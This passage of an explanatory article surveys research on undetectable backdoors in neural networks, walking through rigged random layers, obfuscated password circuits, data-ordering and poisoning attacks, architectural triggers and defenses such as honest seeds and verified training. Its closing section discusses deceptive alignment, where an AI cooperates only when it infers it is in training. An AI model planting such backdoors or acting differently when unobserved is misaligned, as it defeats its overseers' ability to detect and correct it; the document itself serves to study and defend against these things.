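This key preserves an answer, unlike the 2022 cosine key, which reverses one. Snoogle could not use it to get a rejected loan application approved. It could only help a customer who would be approved anyway change the application's details without losing the approval.

Collisions matter more in systems that compare inputs. For example, a photo-matching system may turn each photo into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and treat two photos as the same if their embeddings are close. The key holder can alter a photo and still get a match, but the alteration is always z or a multiple of it, which looks like fine noise spread over the whole image. The key doesn't let its holder choose two unrelated photos and make them match.

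Like the cosine key, this key leaks to anyone who sees both versions of an input. Randomized smoothing does not help the client, because it limits how fast a model's output can change, and this backdoor makes the output change too little.

### Why the rigged layer looks honest

In a rigged matrix, every row is almost at right angles to z. Honest matrices usually have such a vector too, because there are 2ⁿ possible choices of z, so having one isn't suspicious.

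Call z a solution for A if all m entries of Az lie between −κ√n and κ√n. For one fixed z, an honest row meets this limit with a probability q of about 0.8κ, and all m rows meet it with probability qᵐ. The expected number of solutions is therefore

2ⁿ × qᵐ,

which equals 1 when q is 2^(−n/m). With n = 10,000 and m = 100, this happens when the limit on the entries of Az is about 10⁻²⁸. Doubling the limit multiplies the expected number of solutions by 2¹⁰⁰, so an honest matrix has an enormous number of solutions at even slightly looser limits.

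The dishonest procedure still produces some matrices more often than an honest draw would, and others less often. It picks z first and then a matrix for which z is a solution, so a matrix with more solutions can come up in more ways. Suppose an honest draw were equally likely to give a matrix with 80 solutions or one with 120. The dishonest procedure would give the matrix with 80 solutions 40% of the time and the one with 120 solutions 60% of the time, so the total variation distance between the two distributions would be 0.1.

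In general, if N is the number of solutions of an honest matrix, the distance is half the average of

|N / (mean of N) − 1|.

The rigged matrix is hard to recognize if N is usually close to its mean. Bogdanov and colleagues show that N is usually this close by calculating the average of N², which amounts to counting pairs of solutions. If any two candidates were solutions independently of each other, the average of N² would be almost exactly the square of the mean, and N would hardly vary.

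They are not quite independent, because the same matrix multiplies both. Let ρ be the number of entries in which two candidates agree minus the number in which they differ, divided by n. If one candidate meets the limit in a given row, the other's chance of meeting it there rises by a factor of at most 1/√(1 − ρ²). Over m rows, that makes

(1 − ρ²)^(−m/2).

For two randomly chosen candidates, ρ² averages 1/n, so the factor is typically about 1 + m/(2n). The variance of N, relative to the square of its mean, is therefore of order m/n, and the distance is of order √(m/n). The full theorem adds a logarithmic factor and a term that shrinks exponentially with m. Most of the variance of N comes from the many pairs of nearly unrelated candidates. Pairs that agree almost everywhere are much more strongly correlated, but there are too few of them to matter.

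### A test that almost reaches the limit

The client can do almost as well as this bound allows by summing the squares of all the weights. The sum averages mn for an honest matrix but about m(n − 1) for a rigged one, because each rigged row has lost nearly all of its component along z.

With n = 10,000 and m = 100, the averages are 1,000,000 and 999,900, and the standard deviation is about 1,400. A client who flags every total below some cutoff as suspicious gets an advantage of at most about 3%. The layer needs about 800 inputs per output to reduce this test's advantage to 1%.

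The new result limits every test to an advantage of order √(m/n), which is small but not negligible by cryptographers' standard. The 2022 cosine construction guarantees a negligible advantage, but only against efficient tests.

That chance could matter for a provider who plants this backdoor in many models, because each model adds a little evidence. Clients who pooled the totals from about 3,200 layers of this size would see a combined difference of four standard deviations. The rigged layer is therefore less well hidden than a rigged point in Dual EC, but the gap narrows as the compression gets stronger.

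### How much the key is worth

A hidden key is useless if outsiders can do just as well without it. Bogdanov and colleagues therefore define the strength of a backdoor as

(smallest output difference an efficient outsider can achieve) / (largest output difference with the key).

The outsider may use any two different inputs, including two that differ by 1 in a single entry. The key holder must produce a collision for every input. The key is useful only if its strength exceeds 1, and the strength of the 2022 cosine key does not. The outsider must be efficient, because an outsider with unlimited computing power could find z by trying every possibility.

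With the key, the entries of Az can be as small as about √n × 2^(−n/m). Without it, the best known efficient algorithm for ±1 vectors reaches a κ of order √(m/n). If certain lattice problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient algorithm can make all the entries smaller than 1/m^ε, for any fixed ε above 0. The gap between the two grows like 2^(n/m), but the rest of the network uses up part of it. Ignoring constant factors, the strength is at least

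α^d × 2^(n/m) / (√n × m^(1/2 + ε) × γ^(d−1)).

Here d is the number of layers, α is the slope of the leaky ReLU units, and γ bounds how unevenly each later layer stretches distances in different directions. If every later layer stretches distances equally in all directions, γ is 1.

With n = 10,000 and m = 100, 2^(n/m) is about 10³⁰. Dividing by √n × √m leaves 10²⁷. In a ten-layer network with a slope of 0.01, the factor α^d reduces this to about 10⁷, even if γ is 1. Each further layer divides the result by 100, so with 14 layers the formula no longer guarantees any advantage. The trainer can make up for this with stronger compression, since reducing m to 50 raises 2^(n/m) to about 10⁶⁰.

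### The experiments

Bogdanov and colleagues tried the construction on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 grayscale pictures of clothing in ten categories. The frozen first layer reduced each picture's 784 pixels to 256 numbers. The network produced embeddings, because a classifier with ten outputs would have had to compress again in a later layer. A linear classifier on the embeddings got about 89% of the test pictures right, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models. Networks that meet the three conditions can therefore learn something useful.

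The researchers added a multiple of z to the pictures to make the alteration visible. They first moved all pixel values toward gray so that none would leave the permitted range, which lowered the accuracy to about 86.5%. In their example, the embedding of an ankle boot picture was much closer to that of its altered version than to that of another ankle boot.

This shows that the key works, but the theorem guarantees little at these sizes. √(m/n) is 0.57, even before the constant and logarithmic factors, so the bound barely limits how well a test can tell a rigged layer from an honest one. The sum of squares would be 256 lower in a rigged layer, with a standard deviation of about 634, which gives the client an advantage of about 16%. The researchers left the exact distance for concrete sizes to future work.

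The strength formula gives no guarantee here either, because 2^(784/256) is only about 8, while √n × √m is 448. An honest matrix of this size should have about one ±1 vector that keeps all 256 outputs within 4.2 of zero, according to the formula for the expected number of solutions. An outsider can do better by changing one pixel by 1, which typically moves each output by about 1.

The trainer can still plant a much better key, but honestly generated matrices practically never contain one. For example, the chance that such a matrix has a key with all outputs within 0.01 of zero is below 10⁻⁶⁷¹. A client with unlimited computing power could search for such a key and treat its existence as proof of tampering.

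A separate experiment tested how hard the key is to find in a single layer with 100 inputs. The researchers planted a key and ran three search algorithms, which could also leave entries of the input unchanged. One algorithm picked the best single entry to change, and the other two came from earlier work. The table compares the lengths of Az, which appear to be divided by √n. The last column is estimated from the formula for the expected number of solutions, not measured in the experiment.

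| Outputs m | Planted key | Three search algorithms | Best ±1 vector expected in an honest layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.03 to 0.14 | 0.002 |
| 20 | 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.09 to 0.31 | 0.10 |
| 30 | 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.13 to 0.36 | 0.39 |

The planted keys were at least a hundred million times better than anything the algorithms found. But they were at least ten million times better than the best vector an honest layer should contain, so the statistical guarantee does not cover them. For m = 10, a key covered by the guarantee would be more than ten times as good as the search results, but for m = 20 or 30 it would be no better.

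Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge that their strongest keys are no longer statistically hidden, so a client with unlimited computing power could detect them. They consider it plausible that no efficient test could, but leave this open. If they are right, these keys are as well hidden in practice as the 2022 backdoors.

An extremely small κ also exposes the key z, because the LLL algorithm, a standard method for finding short vectors in lattices, can then recover it. In experiments with up to 50 inputs and 0.3 outputs per input, LLL failed as long as κ was at least 10^(−m/3), which is 10⁻⁵ for m = 15 outputs. The researchers expect rounding errors to make LLL fail in larger layers.

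They also ran a standard normality test on the rows of a rigged matrix, and all the p-values were above 0.1. This is weak evidence that the backdoor is hidden, because the test measures only the shape of each row's distribution, which the correction barely affects.

### What honest coins remove

Unlike a cosine key that fits every row, a colliding vector in a strongly compressing layer does not prove tampering, because honest layers contain such vectors too. An agreed seed does not remove these vectors, but it forces the trainer to search for one like everyone else instead of planting it.

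This protection depends on the search being hard. If somebody discovered a fast algorithm for it, anyone could find collisions in honestly drawn layers, and an agreed seed would not help.

The seed also stops a dishonest auditor from planting a key, as long as a fixed hash function expands it. If the auditor picks z first and then looks for a seed that fits, each seed works with probability roughly 2⁻ⁿ. A small change in the limit on Az changes this probability by a factor of order 2ᵐ, but with n = 10,000 and m = 100, even 2²⁵⁶ seeds are far too few. The auditor would instead have to expand a seed and then search for a vector that fits it, which nobody knows how to do efficiently.

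Letting the verifier choose the random initialization would also rule out a legitimate use of the construction. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that a trainer could keep z as proof of having made the model. Anyone could verify the claim by running the model on z and on an input of all zeros and checking that the outputs nearly match. A trainer who wanted this proof would need permission to choose the first layer.

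### A password inside an obfuscated network

Other attackers change the network after training instead of tampering with the training randomness. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, by Alkis Kalavasis and colleagues, describes a hypothetical consultancy that scrambles its models before delivery to protect its trade secrets. The consultancy uses indistinguishability obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that its workings are hard to understand. If two programs of equal size give the same output on every input, no efficient test can tell their obfuscated versions apart.

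The attack takes four steps:

1. Train a network honestly and convert it into a Boolean circuit, which computes with single bits.
2. Add a check of the least significant digits of the input. If they contain a secret password and a valid digital signature of the other digits, the circuit gives the answer the attacker wants.
3. Obfuscate the circuit.
4. Convert it back into a neural network.

The circuit stores G(s) rather than the password s, where G is a pseudorandom generator that doubles the length of its input, and compares it with G of whatever the user supplies. If G(s) were replaced with a truly random string, no efficient test could detect the change. With 128-bit passwords, G has at most 2¹²⁸ outputs among 2²⁵⁶ possible strings, so a random string almost certainly has no matching password. The check then never succeeds, and the circuit gives the same output as an honest one on every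 input. Obfuscation therefore makes the circuit with the random string indistinguishable from the honest one, so the backdoor is undetectable.

The backdoor is computationally white-box undetectable, meaning that any efficient test has only a negligible advantage at detecting it. Signatures also fix the main weakness of the cosine key. Each altered application needs its own signature, so a customer who buys one can't make another.

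But the guarantee compares the backdoored network with an honest network that has also been obfuscated. A client who expects an ordinary network would notice the difference at once. There are no experimental results, and Bogdanov and colleagues describe the necessary obfuscation as far from practical.

The attack extends to language models. The delivered model contains an honest model and a malicious one, and a password hidden in the wording of the prompt switches between them. This version has no signature, so anyone who sees a password can reuse it.

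### A sparse secret in a pre-trained classifier

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, by Sarthak Choudhary and colleagues, attacks ordinary image classifiers that somebody has already trained. In such a classifier, an encoder turns the image into an embedding, and one or more fully connected layers turn the embedding into an answer. The attacker leaves the encoder unchanged and proceeds as follows:

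1. Pick a few random positions in the embedding. Out of 512, there can be at most 22.
2. Find a small pattern that, when added to an image, mainly changes the embedding at these positions. The average change gives a secret direction.
3. In each fully connected layer, add random multiples of the secret direction to some of the weights, so that the layer passes the signal on. The last layer directs it to the class the attacker has chosen.
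4. Add Gaussian noise to the same weights to hide the changes.

The proof compares this model with one that has only the noise added. Telling the two apart is at least as hard as sparse PCA, the problem behind the 2022 ReLU backdoor. The guarantee is again computational and white-box, but it only requires a test's advantage to approach zero as the layers get wider, not to be negligible.

Choudhary and colleagues argue that the noisy model is a fair comparison. If the original classifier's answers are clear enough, the noise doesn't change any of them, so a detector that never rejects a clean model has to accept the noisy one. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, by Marte Eggen and colleagues, objects that natural training doesn't produce weights with this added noise. The objection matters in practice because a client could reject every model that shows signs of such noise, though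 this would also turn away some harmless ones. The proof doesn't show that this strategy would fail.

On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded on 99.5% of altered images with a simple convolutional network, 93.5% with ResNet-18 and 99.6% with a small Vision Transformer. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and a client who knew what accuracy to expect might notice the larger drops. Three published detectors had an average advantage of 0.12 across nine combinations of model and dataset. Fine-tuning on clean data only sometimes weakened the backdoor.

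### Strengthening a direction the network has learned

Eggen and colleagues hide a direction that already separates two classes inside the network, rather than a random one, because they expect a change along it to look like something the network learned.

They add an extra layer before the output and train the network normally. They then fit a linear classifier that separates the layer's outputs for a source class, such as pictures of ships, from those for a target class, such as trucks. This gives them a direction from one class to the other. They keep only its largest entries and multiply the extra layer's weights by a matrix that increases their variance along the resulting direction. Finally, they merge the extra layer into the output layer, which restores the original architecture, and compute an image pattern that exploits the change. For this last step, they need at most 500 images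 from the source class.

The researchers only conjecture that the backdoor is undetectable. The 2022 proof does not cover trained weights, and it requires a random secret direction, but the direction used here is not random. The researchers also assume that the client can't train clean models for comparison.

They tested 16 pairs of classes, using ResNet-18 and a Vision Transformer on photographs and medical images. To measure what the backdoor added, they tried the same image pattern on the clean model. Here are four of the pairs:

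| Model and images | Intended change | Success on clean model | Success on backdoored model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision Transformer, blood cells | Basophil to eosinophil | 0% | 89% |
| ResNet-18, photographs | Ship to truck | 33% | 93% |
| Vision Transformer, photographs | Car to truck | 91% | 95% |
| Vision Transformer, tissue samples | Adipose to background | 96% | 100% |

Over all 16 pairs, the average was 53% on the clean models and 93% on the backdoored ones. In some pairs, the pattern produced most of the effect even without a backdoor. Eggen and colleagues call the loss of accuracy minimal. It was at most three percentage points for the Vision Transformer, but one ResNet-18 model fell from 93% to 84%.

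A well-known detector, Neural Cleanse, found none of the 16 backdoors. Removing inactive weights, limiting large ones or adding noise to all weights left the backdoors with success rates between 35% and 100%. These results are evidence only against the defenses tested, and a better detector could still find these backdoors.

### When checking the seed is enough

A verifier can block the backdoor by Bogdanov and colleagues by checking that the frozen layer exactly matches the agreed seed. The other three attacks change the network after training, so blocking them also requires evidence that the delivered weights came from the agreed run.

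In their lecture notes, Alam and Saalmann likewise combine honest randomness with a cryptographic proof of honest training. To defend against these attacks, the proof has to cover every step until the model is delivered, including any conversion, merging of layers or added noise.

The proof for the obfuscated network would have to cover the obfuscation as well as the training. Obfuscation also uses random numbers, and publishing them could reveal what it is meant to hide. The version of Blum's protocol in which only the trainer learns the seed would suit this case, though the proof would require even more computation than a proof of training alone.

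The noise in Choudhary and colleagues' attack is a special case because it can be part of the agreed procedure, if the trainer openly adds Gaussian noise to every model before release. The attacker's secret is then hidden in a rigged random draw, much as in the 2022 attack. Computing the noise from the agreed seed would remove the secret, provided the verifier also checks the weights to which the trainer added the noise.

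Verified training would stop an attacker from strengthening a direction, as Eggen and colleagues did, but the honest model would still contain that direction. Someone with a copy of the model could compute an image pattern for it, and in Eggen and colleagues' experiments such patterns already worked about half the time.

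## What an attacker can still do when the randomness is honest

An honestly chosen seed stops the trainer from hiding secrets in the random numbers. A dishonest trainer's other options depend on how much of the training run the verifier has fixed and checked.

| What the trainer still controls | What an attacker can do with it | What would prevent this |
|---|---|---|
| The order of the data | Steer training with unaltered examples | Computing every random choice from the seed |
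| The finished weights | Add a hidden module after training | Verifying the run up to delivery |
| The training data | Teach the model a secret trigger | Data from a source the client trusts |
| The architecture | Build the trigger into the code | Code that the client chose or inspected |
| The whole procedure, as a hired expert | Combine the previous two | Left open in the 2022 paper |

### Choosing the order of the data

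If the agreed seed fixes only the starting weights, the trainer can still choose the order of the training examples. The order matters because each training step starts from the weights left by the previous one. For example, suppose a model has a single weight that starts at 0 and moves halfway toward the label of each example. If the labels are 1 and then 0, the weight moves to 0.5 and then to 0.25. In the opposite order, it stays at 0 and then moves to 0.5.

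In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) turned this effect into an attack that leaves every training example unaltered. Their attacker controls something between the data and the model, such as the software that reads files from a disk. In the harder version, the attacker can't see the model, so they train a smaller stand-in on the same data and rank the examples by the stand-in's error. The attacker then feeds the examples to the real model from easiest to hardest, for instance, or alternates between the two ends of the ranking.

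The researchers tried four such orders on two image collections and a set of news articles. Here is the best test accuracy that each model reached, with batches of 32 examples:

| Data | Normal training | Whole batches reordered | Examples re-sorted across batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ten classes of photographs | 90.5% | 78% to 80% | 26% to 31% |
| CIFAR-100, a hundred classes | 75.6% | 51% to 54% | 18% to 31% |
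| AG News, news articles | 90.9% | 90% to 92% | 57% to 89% |

The image models in the last column did best in their first pass through the data, when the attacker was still only collecting examples. After that, most did no better than guessing. Attacking a single pass could also do lasting damage. In one case, reordering the batches in the tenth pass left accuracy three percentage points lower at the hundredth.

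This is sabotage, and the bank's ordinary accuracy test would reveal it. To plant a backdoor, the attacker also has to choose which examples go into a batch, repeating some and leaving out others. The attack works because a training step uses only the average gradient of a batch, and very different batches can have nearly the same average. Suppose training on pictures with a trigger pattern would give the gradient (0.8, 0.4). Two untouched pictures with the gradients (1.0, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.7) have the same average, so training on them has the same effect on the model.

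Shumailov and colleagues searched 300 random batches of untouched pictures for the one whose gradient was closest to the target gradient. With a flag-like pattern over the whole picture as the trigger, the model put up to 91% of test pictures in the attacker's chosen class if the attacker could compute the model's own gradients, and up to 68% if the attacker used a stand-in model. These results varied between target classes, with standard deviations of 13 and 19 percentage points respectively. Training on openly altered pictures achieved over 99%. A trigger of nine white lines worked on at most 34% of pictures with the model's own gradients and 18% with a stand-in, where chance would give 10%.

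A verifier can prevent all of this by computing every random choice from the same seed and checking that the trainer followed the resulting order. This reveals any example that appears twice or not at all. The memorization test by Choi and colleagues is not enough for this check because it would miss examples rearranged within a segment of the run, so the verifier has to repeat each segment in the order the seed prescribes.

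### Editing a model that nobody checks

If nobody checks the training run, the trainer can train the model honestly and then add a digital-signature backdoor, which works on any model. Goldwasser and colleagues described this backdoor in their 2022 paper, where they introduce it with a simpler version based on a checksum.

The attacker divides the input's numbers into n groups and picks a secret string of n bits. An added module counts the non-negative numbers in each group and notes 1 if the count is odd and 0 if it is even. If the n results match the secret string, the module overrides the model's answer. Here is an example with three groups of two numbers:

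| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | 0.4, −0.2 | 0.7, 0.1 | −0.3, −0.5 |
| Checksum | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Secret string | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Altered input | 0.4, −0.2 | 0.7, 0.1 | 0.3, −0.5 |
| New checksum | 1 | 0 | 1 |

An ordinary input matches a randomly chosen string with probability 1 in 2ⁿ, so the module practically never activates by accident. The attacker has to change at most n signs, plus one more to set the module's answer. However, anyone who inspects the module can read the secret string and use the backdoor too.

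Digital signatures solve this problem for the attacker. The module now reads an input x as three parts: the main content w, a single bit y for the desired answer, and a string σ of n bits. The backdoored model's output is

- (−1)^y, if σ is a valid signature of w and y;
- h(x), the original model's answer, otherwise.

To use the backdoor, the attacker signs w and y with a private key and writes the signature into the last part of the input. The module contains only the public key, which is enough to check signatures but not to make them. Even someone with the complete network can't find an input on which it differs from the original without forging a signature. The attacker doesn't need the training data, and the proof assumes only that one-way functions exist.

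A client who inspects the network may still notice that it contains a signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues describe lattice-based signatures whose checks fit into a network about four layers deep and look more like the result of ordinary training, but they could not prove that this resemblance hides the checks. Verified training removes the need to search for a signature check, because the agreed code would not have produced one.

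### Teaching a trigger through the data

Even if all the randomness is honest and the verifier has checked the whole run, a trainer who supplies the data can still poison it by adding examples that always pair a secret trigger with the answer the attacker wants. The trainer commits to this data before learning the seed and then trains exactly as agreed. The attack doesn't depend on a particular seed, because training on the poisoned examples teaches the model the trigger from many different starting points.

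How many examples this takes depends on the trigger. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) tested four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The training data combined lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023 with nine times as much ordinary text. A list counted as a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512, and the model had to respond to triggers with a fixed hostile sentence. Kaneko also trained a defender, a copy of the same base model, on the same number of labeled examples to detect whether a new list was a trigger.

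| Trigger examples in training | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49% to 52% | 48% to 54% |
| 100 | 53% to 62% | 51% to 59% |
| 1,000 | 68% to 83% | 67% to 79% |
| 10,000 | 86% to 94% | 85% to 93% |

The attacker's accuracy is the average of the share of triggered inputs that produced the hostile sentence and the share of other inputs that did not. Guessing gives 50%, so ten examples achieved nothing with this trigger. A reliable backdoor took thousands.

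Kaneko then made the trigger harder to learn. The new rule multiplied each of the 16 numbers by a secret weight and added the results. A list was a trigger if this sum left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. Even with 10,000 trigger examples, both the attacker and the defender stayed at about 50% accuracy on new lists. The attacked models classified 82% to 87% of their training examples correctly, so they had memorized many of them without learning the rule.

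### Installing a rule means learning it

The experiment illustrates a general result. Kaneko uses "verifier" to mean the rule that decides which inputs are triggers, not the party that checks a training run. This rule, V, gives V(x) = 1 if x is a trigger and V(x) = 0 otherwise. An attack counts as poisoning if V affects training only through the examples' labels. The architecture, starting weights, settings and all random coins must be independent of V, and the training inputs must come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the attacker later uses the backdoor.

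The question is whether such an attack can give the attacker a cryptographic advantage. Kaneko defines this advantage as a rule that the attacker can install efficiently, but that no efficient defender has more than a negligible chance of reconstructing, even approximately, from labeled examples.

The key lemma rules this out with a short argument. Let S be the attacker's labeled examples and Train(S) the resulting model. Let B(model, x) be 1 if the model gives the planted response to x, and 0 otherwise. Now define

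h(x) = B(Train(S), x).

If the attack works, h(x) nearly always equals V(x), because the model gives the planted response to triggers and not to other inputs. For example, if half of all inputs are triggers, and the backdoor fails on 10% of triggers and activates on 2% of other inputs, h is wrong on 6% of inputs. The attacker's training procedure is therefore an efficient method for learning V from examples.

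Poisoning can install only a rule that is efficiently learnable, so a defender with as many labeled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure and get an equally good copy of the rule. A secret key doesn't change this, because a poisoning attacker can convey the key to the model only through the labels.

An agreed seed makes this result more useful. The result does not cover the 2022 cosine backdoor, where the attacker's secret enters through the random coins, or the signature backdoor, where the attacker edits the model directly. Honest randomness blocks the cosine backdoor, and verified training blocks the signature backdoor. If the client also chose the architecture, an attacker can act only through the data.

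Even then, the lemma doesn't cover training inputs that the attacker has optimized using a secret key, because their distribution differs from that of the inputs on which the backdoor must work. Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that gains cryptographic protection this way, but the lemma doesn't rule one out.

The defender also needs examples of triggers. The bank has none until somebody catches a manipulated application, and it can't use the lemma to find the first one, to determine whether a model has a backdoor, or to remove a backdoor. A defender who knows what the planted response looks like can more simply run the model on an input and check for that response. A separate copy of the rule is more useful for screening inputs before they reach the model.

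In another of Kaneko's experiments, the defender did not know the trigger, which was the presence of k particular strings in a text, with k from 1 to 10. The defender used an existing search method, Piccolo, to propose likely triggers and then labeled each text by whether the backdoored model gave the planted response. For one or two strings, this worked as well as having the correct labels. For three to eight, it took roughly three times as many examples. With ten strings, most attempts did not reach 95% accuracy within 10,000 examples.

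The evidence for the hard rule is also narrower than the theory. The experiment shows that ordinary fine-tuning didn't learn the rule, but another efficient method might. Kaneko acknowledges that the rule, with only 16 numbers, is too small to be cryptographically secure.

### Judging a single suspicious input

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study a defender who has no known triggers and has to judge one input at a time. They describe the problem as a game:

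1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from a known class of functions.
2. Chance draws a trigger x* from this distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a second function f* from the same class, which gives a different answer from f on x* but differs from f on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each with probability ½, and has to say which.

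The trigger must be random, because an attacker who could choose it could too easily plant an undetectable backdoor. This requirement limits how far the results apply to Snoogle, which can choose any trigger.

The defender's basic strategy is to train a new function on random inputs labeled by the suspicious one, then compare the two functions' answers on the input in question. Repeating this with new samples and taking a majority vote makes the result more reliable.

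For example, suppose the backdoor changes one answer in 10,000 and the defender uses a sample of 2,000 inputs for each vote. Each sample then has at most a 20% chance of containing an altered answer. The new function's accuracy depends on the VC dimension of the class, the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions from the class can produce every possible combination of answers. If the VC dimension is 10, the defender wins the game with a probability of about 98.5%.

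A defender with unlimited computing power can succeed nearly always if ε is much smaller than one divided by the VC dimension. When computing power is limited, any efficiently learnable class is also efficiently defendable, although the defense may require the backdoor to be rarer.

Defense can even be easier than learning. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input until it reaches an answer. If the inputs are random bits, each test halves the share of inputs that get that far, so a rare exception has to come after many tests. The defender can count the tests and reject an input that needs unusually many, which takes no more work than running the tree once.

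The defender can lose when f can be an arbitrary program. Suppose f gives answers that look random but are computed from a secret key. The attacker makes an altered key that gives the same answers everywhere except at x* and reveals nothing about the correct answer there. The attacker then builds f* from this key, adds the wrong answer for x*, and obfuscates the program. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing.

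| | Kaneko | Christiano and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| How the attacker installs the backdoor | Through labels in the training data | By choosing the function directly |
| Who chooses the trigger | The attacker | Chance |
| What the defender has | The model and many labeled triggers | The function, ordinary inputs and one input to judge |
| When the defense fails | No representative triggers are available | The functions can contain obfuscated programs |

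The two results are compatible because training, not the poisoning attacker, produces the model's function, and Kaneko shows that efficient training can install only efficiently learnable rules. A trainer who writes the model's code has more freedom than a poisoner.

### A trigger in the architecture

In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022), Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues put the trigger into the network's structure instead of its weights. As an example, they modify AlexNet, an image classifier. They add a connection that carries the original picture directly to a layer near the end, and replace that layer with one that also detects a small checkerboard of black and white pixels.

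The detector has no trainable weights. Pixel values p run from −1 for black to 1 for white. For each pixel the detector computes

(e^p − 1)¹⁰ and (e^(−p) − 1)¹⁰.

The detector computes two values for each pixel. The first is about 224 for a white pixel, 0.01 for a black one and 0 for medium gray, and the second reverses black and white. The detector averages each value over a three-by-three-pixel square and multiplies the two averages. With these settings, which come from the researchers' simpler first design, an all-white square gives about 2 and a checkerboard gives about 12,000. The layer adds the product to its normal output, and the checkerboard's 12,000 overwhelms everything the network has computed about the picture.

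The detector has to take the original picture as input, because the attacker cannot predict what the picture will look like after passing through layers with unknown weights. It also has to stay inactive on ordinary pictures, because if it activates too often during training, the network can learn to cancel it out.

One experiment compared this backdoor with two stored in the weights, one from poisoned data and the other from editing a trained network by hand. All three worked on the original model, a VGG-11 classifier. With the architectural backdoor, the model classified 80.2% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, but only 10.0% of pictures with the checkerboard, which is no better than guessing.

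When a client fine-tuned a backdoored traffic-sign classifier on signs from another country, the hand-edited backdoor disappeared after one pass through the data and the poisoned one faded slowly, but the architectural one remained. In the hardest test, the client discarded all the weights, drew new random ones and trained on pictures of faces. This completely removed the other two backdoors, but the checkerboard trigger still cut the architectural version's accuracy by a factor of about eight, to chance level.

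This last test is very close to training with an agreed seed. The client drew the starting weights and the training was honest, but the model still had the backdoor. A proof of training would also be valid, because the checkerboard detector is part of the code the trainer committed to.

*Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles* (Langford et al., 2024) extends this line of work. The 2025 survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* reports that such backdoors, which are built from a network's basic operations, also kept working after full retraining.

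Unlike rigged random weights, an architectural backdoor leaves visible evidence. Bober-Irizar and colleagues point out that it needs a path from the input to a late layer, which an inspector can look for. Finding it may still be hard in networks designed by automatic search, which can be difficult for people to follow. Developers also often copy a network's code from public projects, and small differences between versions of the same network are common. According to the survey, no mainstream benchmark contains detailed labels for malicious structures, so it is hard to measure how well inspectors or automatic tools find them.

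The attacker also cannot choose which wrong answer the network gives, because they don't know the later weights. The version the researchers tested only causes errors, and they say that an attacker who wants a particular answer needs a structure that treats the possible answers differently.

### When the trainer writes the recipe

A bank can prevent both kinds of attack by specifying a standard architecture and supplying its own data, but not if it hires Snoogle for its expertise, because Snoogle then chooses the architecture and the data. Goldwasser and colleagues call this case considerably harder than buying computing power alone.

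The definition of an undetectable backdoor compares the delivered model with one from an honest procedure, Train. If Snoogle writes Train, it can include the backdoor there, and the total variation distance between the distributions of the delivered and "honest" models will be zero. The guarantee still holds, but it only assures the bank that Snoogle followed Train, not that Train is free of backdoors.

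Making Snoogle commit to its code before it learns the seed doesn't help here, because the checkerboard detector works with almost any weights.

The bank could have an independent expert review the recipe, but unusual choices can have good reasons. For example, many ordinary networks contain connections that skip layers, and Snoogle could claim that an extra one improves accuracy. The reviewer can test that claim by removing the connection and retraining, but doing this for every unusual choice would take many training runs. The bank could also restrict Snoogle to well-known components and data that others have examined, but it would then lose some of the expertise it is paying for.

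### Behavior that nobody planted

A model can also learn unwanted behavior without an attacker. Christiano and colleagues study backdoors partly as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which an advanced AI system might learn to cooperate only when subtle cues suggest that it is in training. In their analogy, f is a fully cooperative model and f* is a deceptive one. The two behave alike on nearly all training inputs, and the trigger x* is an input on which f* doesn't cooperate.

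An honest seed does not protect against a training procedure that sometimes produces deceptive models even when followed honestly. It ensures only that the trainer did not pick an unusual outcome. If an honest procedure produced a deceptive model in one run out of three, it would still do so with an honest seed, and every proof of training would be valid.

The defenses against planted backdoors don't easily carry over to deceptive alignment either. In the game, they exploit the fact that the attacker has to make the backdoor work for a random trigger. In deceptive alignment, nobody draws a trigger at random, and the behavior arises from the architecture and the training data. A defender who trains a fresh model on the suspicious model's answers might reproduce the behavior, since a similar process produced it the first time.

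Christiano and colleagues see more promise in defenses that examine how a model reaches an answer, as the question-counting method does for decision trees. If a model behaves differently because it has inferred that it is not in training, a defender might be able to spot the mechanism behind that inference. The researchers have few examples of such methods, though. One obvious approach is to look for parts of the model that receive an unusual combination of signals, but this can fail.

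Thomas Read found a counterexample that uses two logical formulas. With four inputs, each 0 or 1, they are

- f = x₄ and x₃;
- f* = (((x₁ or (x₄ and x₂)) and x₂) or (x₄ and x₃)) and x₃.

They disagree on only one of the 16 possible inputs, (1, 1, 1, 0). The same pattern works for any number of input bits, so the disagreement can be as rare as one likes. Yet on random inputs, every "and" and "or" in f* receives each combination of signals at least one-eighth of the time, so the trigger causes nothing unusual at any single step.

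Defenders have an advantage over the client in the game when they can access the whole training process. In the obfuscated program example, a defender with the original key could easily find the trigger. For a trained model, the corresponding information would be the data, the code and the seed. With these, researchers can repeat the run, apart from hardware noise, and look for when a behavior first appears. They can also train with other seeds to see how often it appears. Christiano and colleagues call for research into whether such information makes detection feasible.
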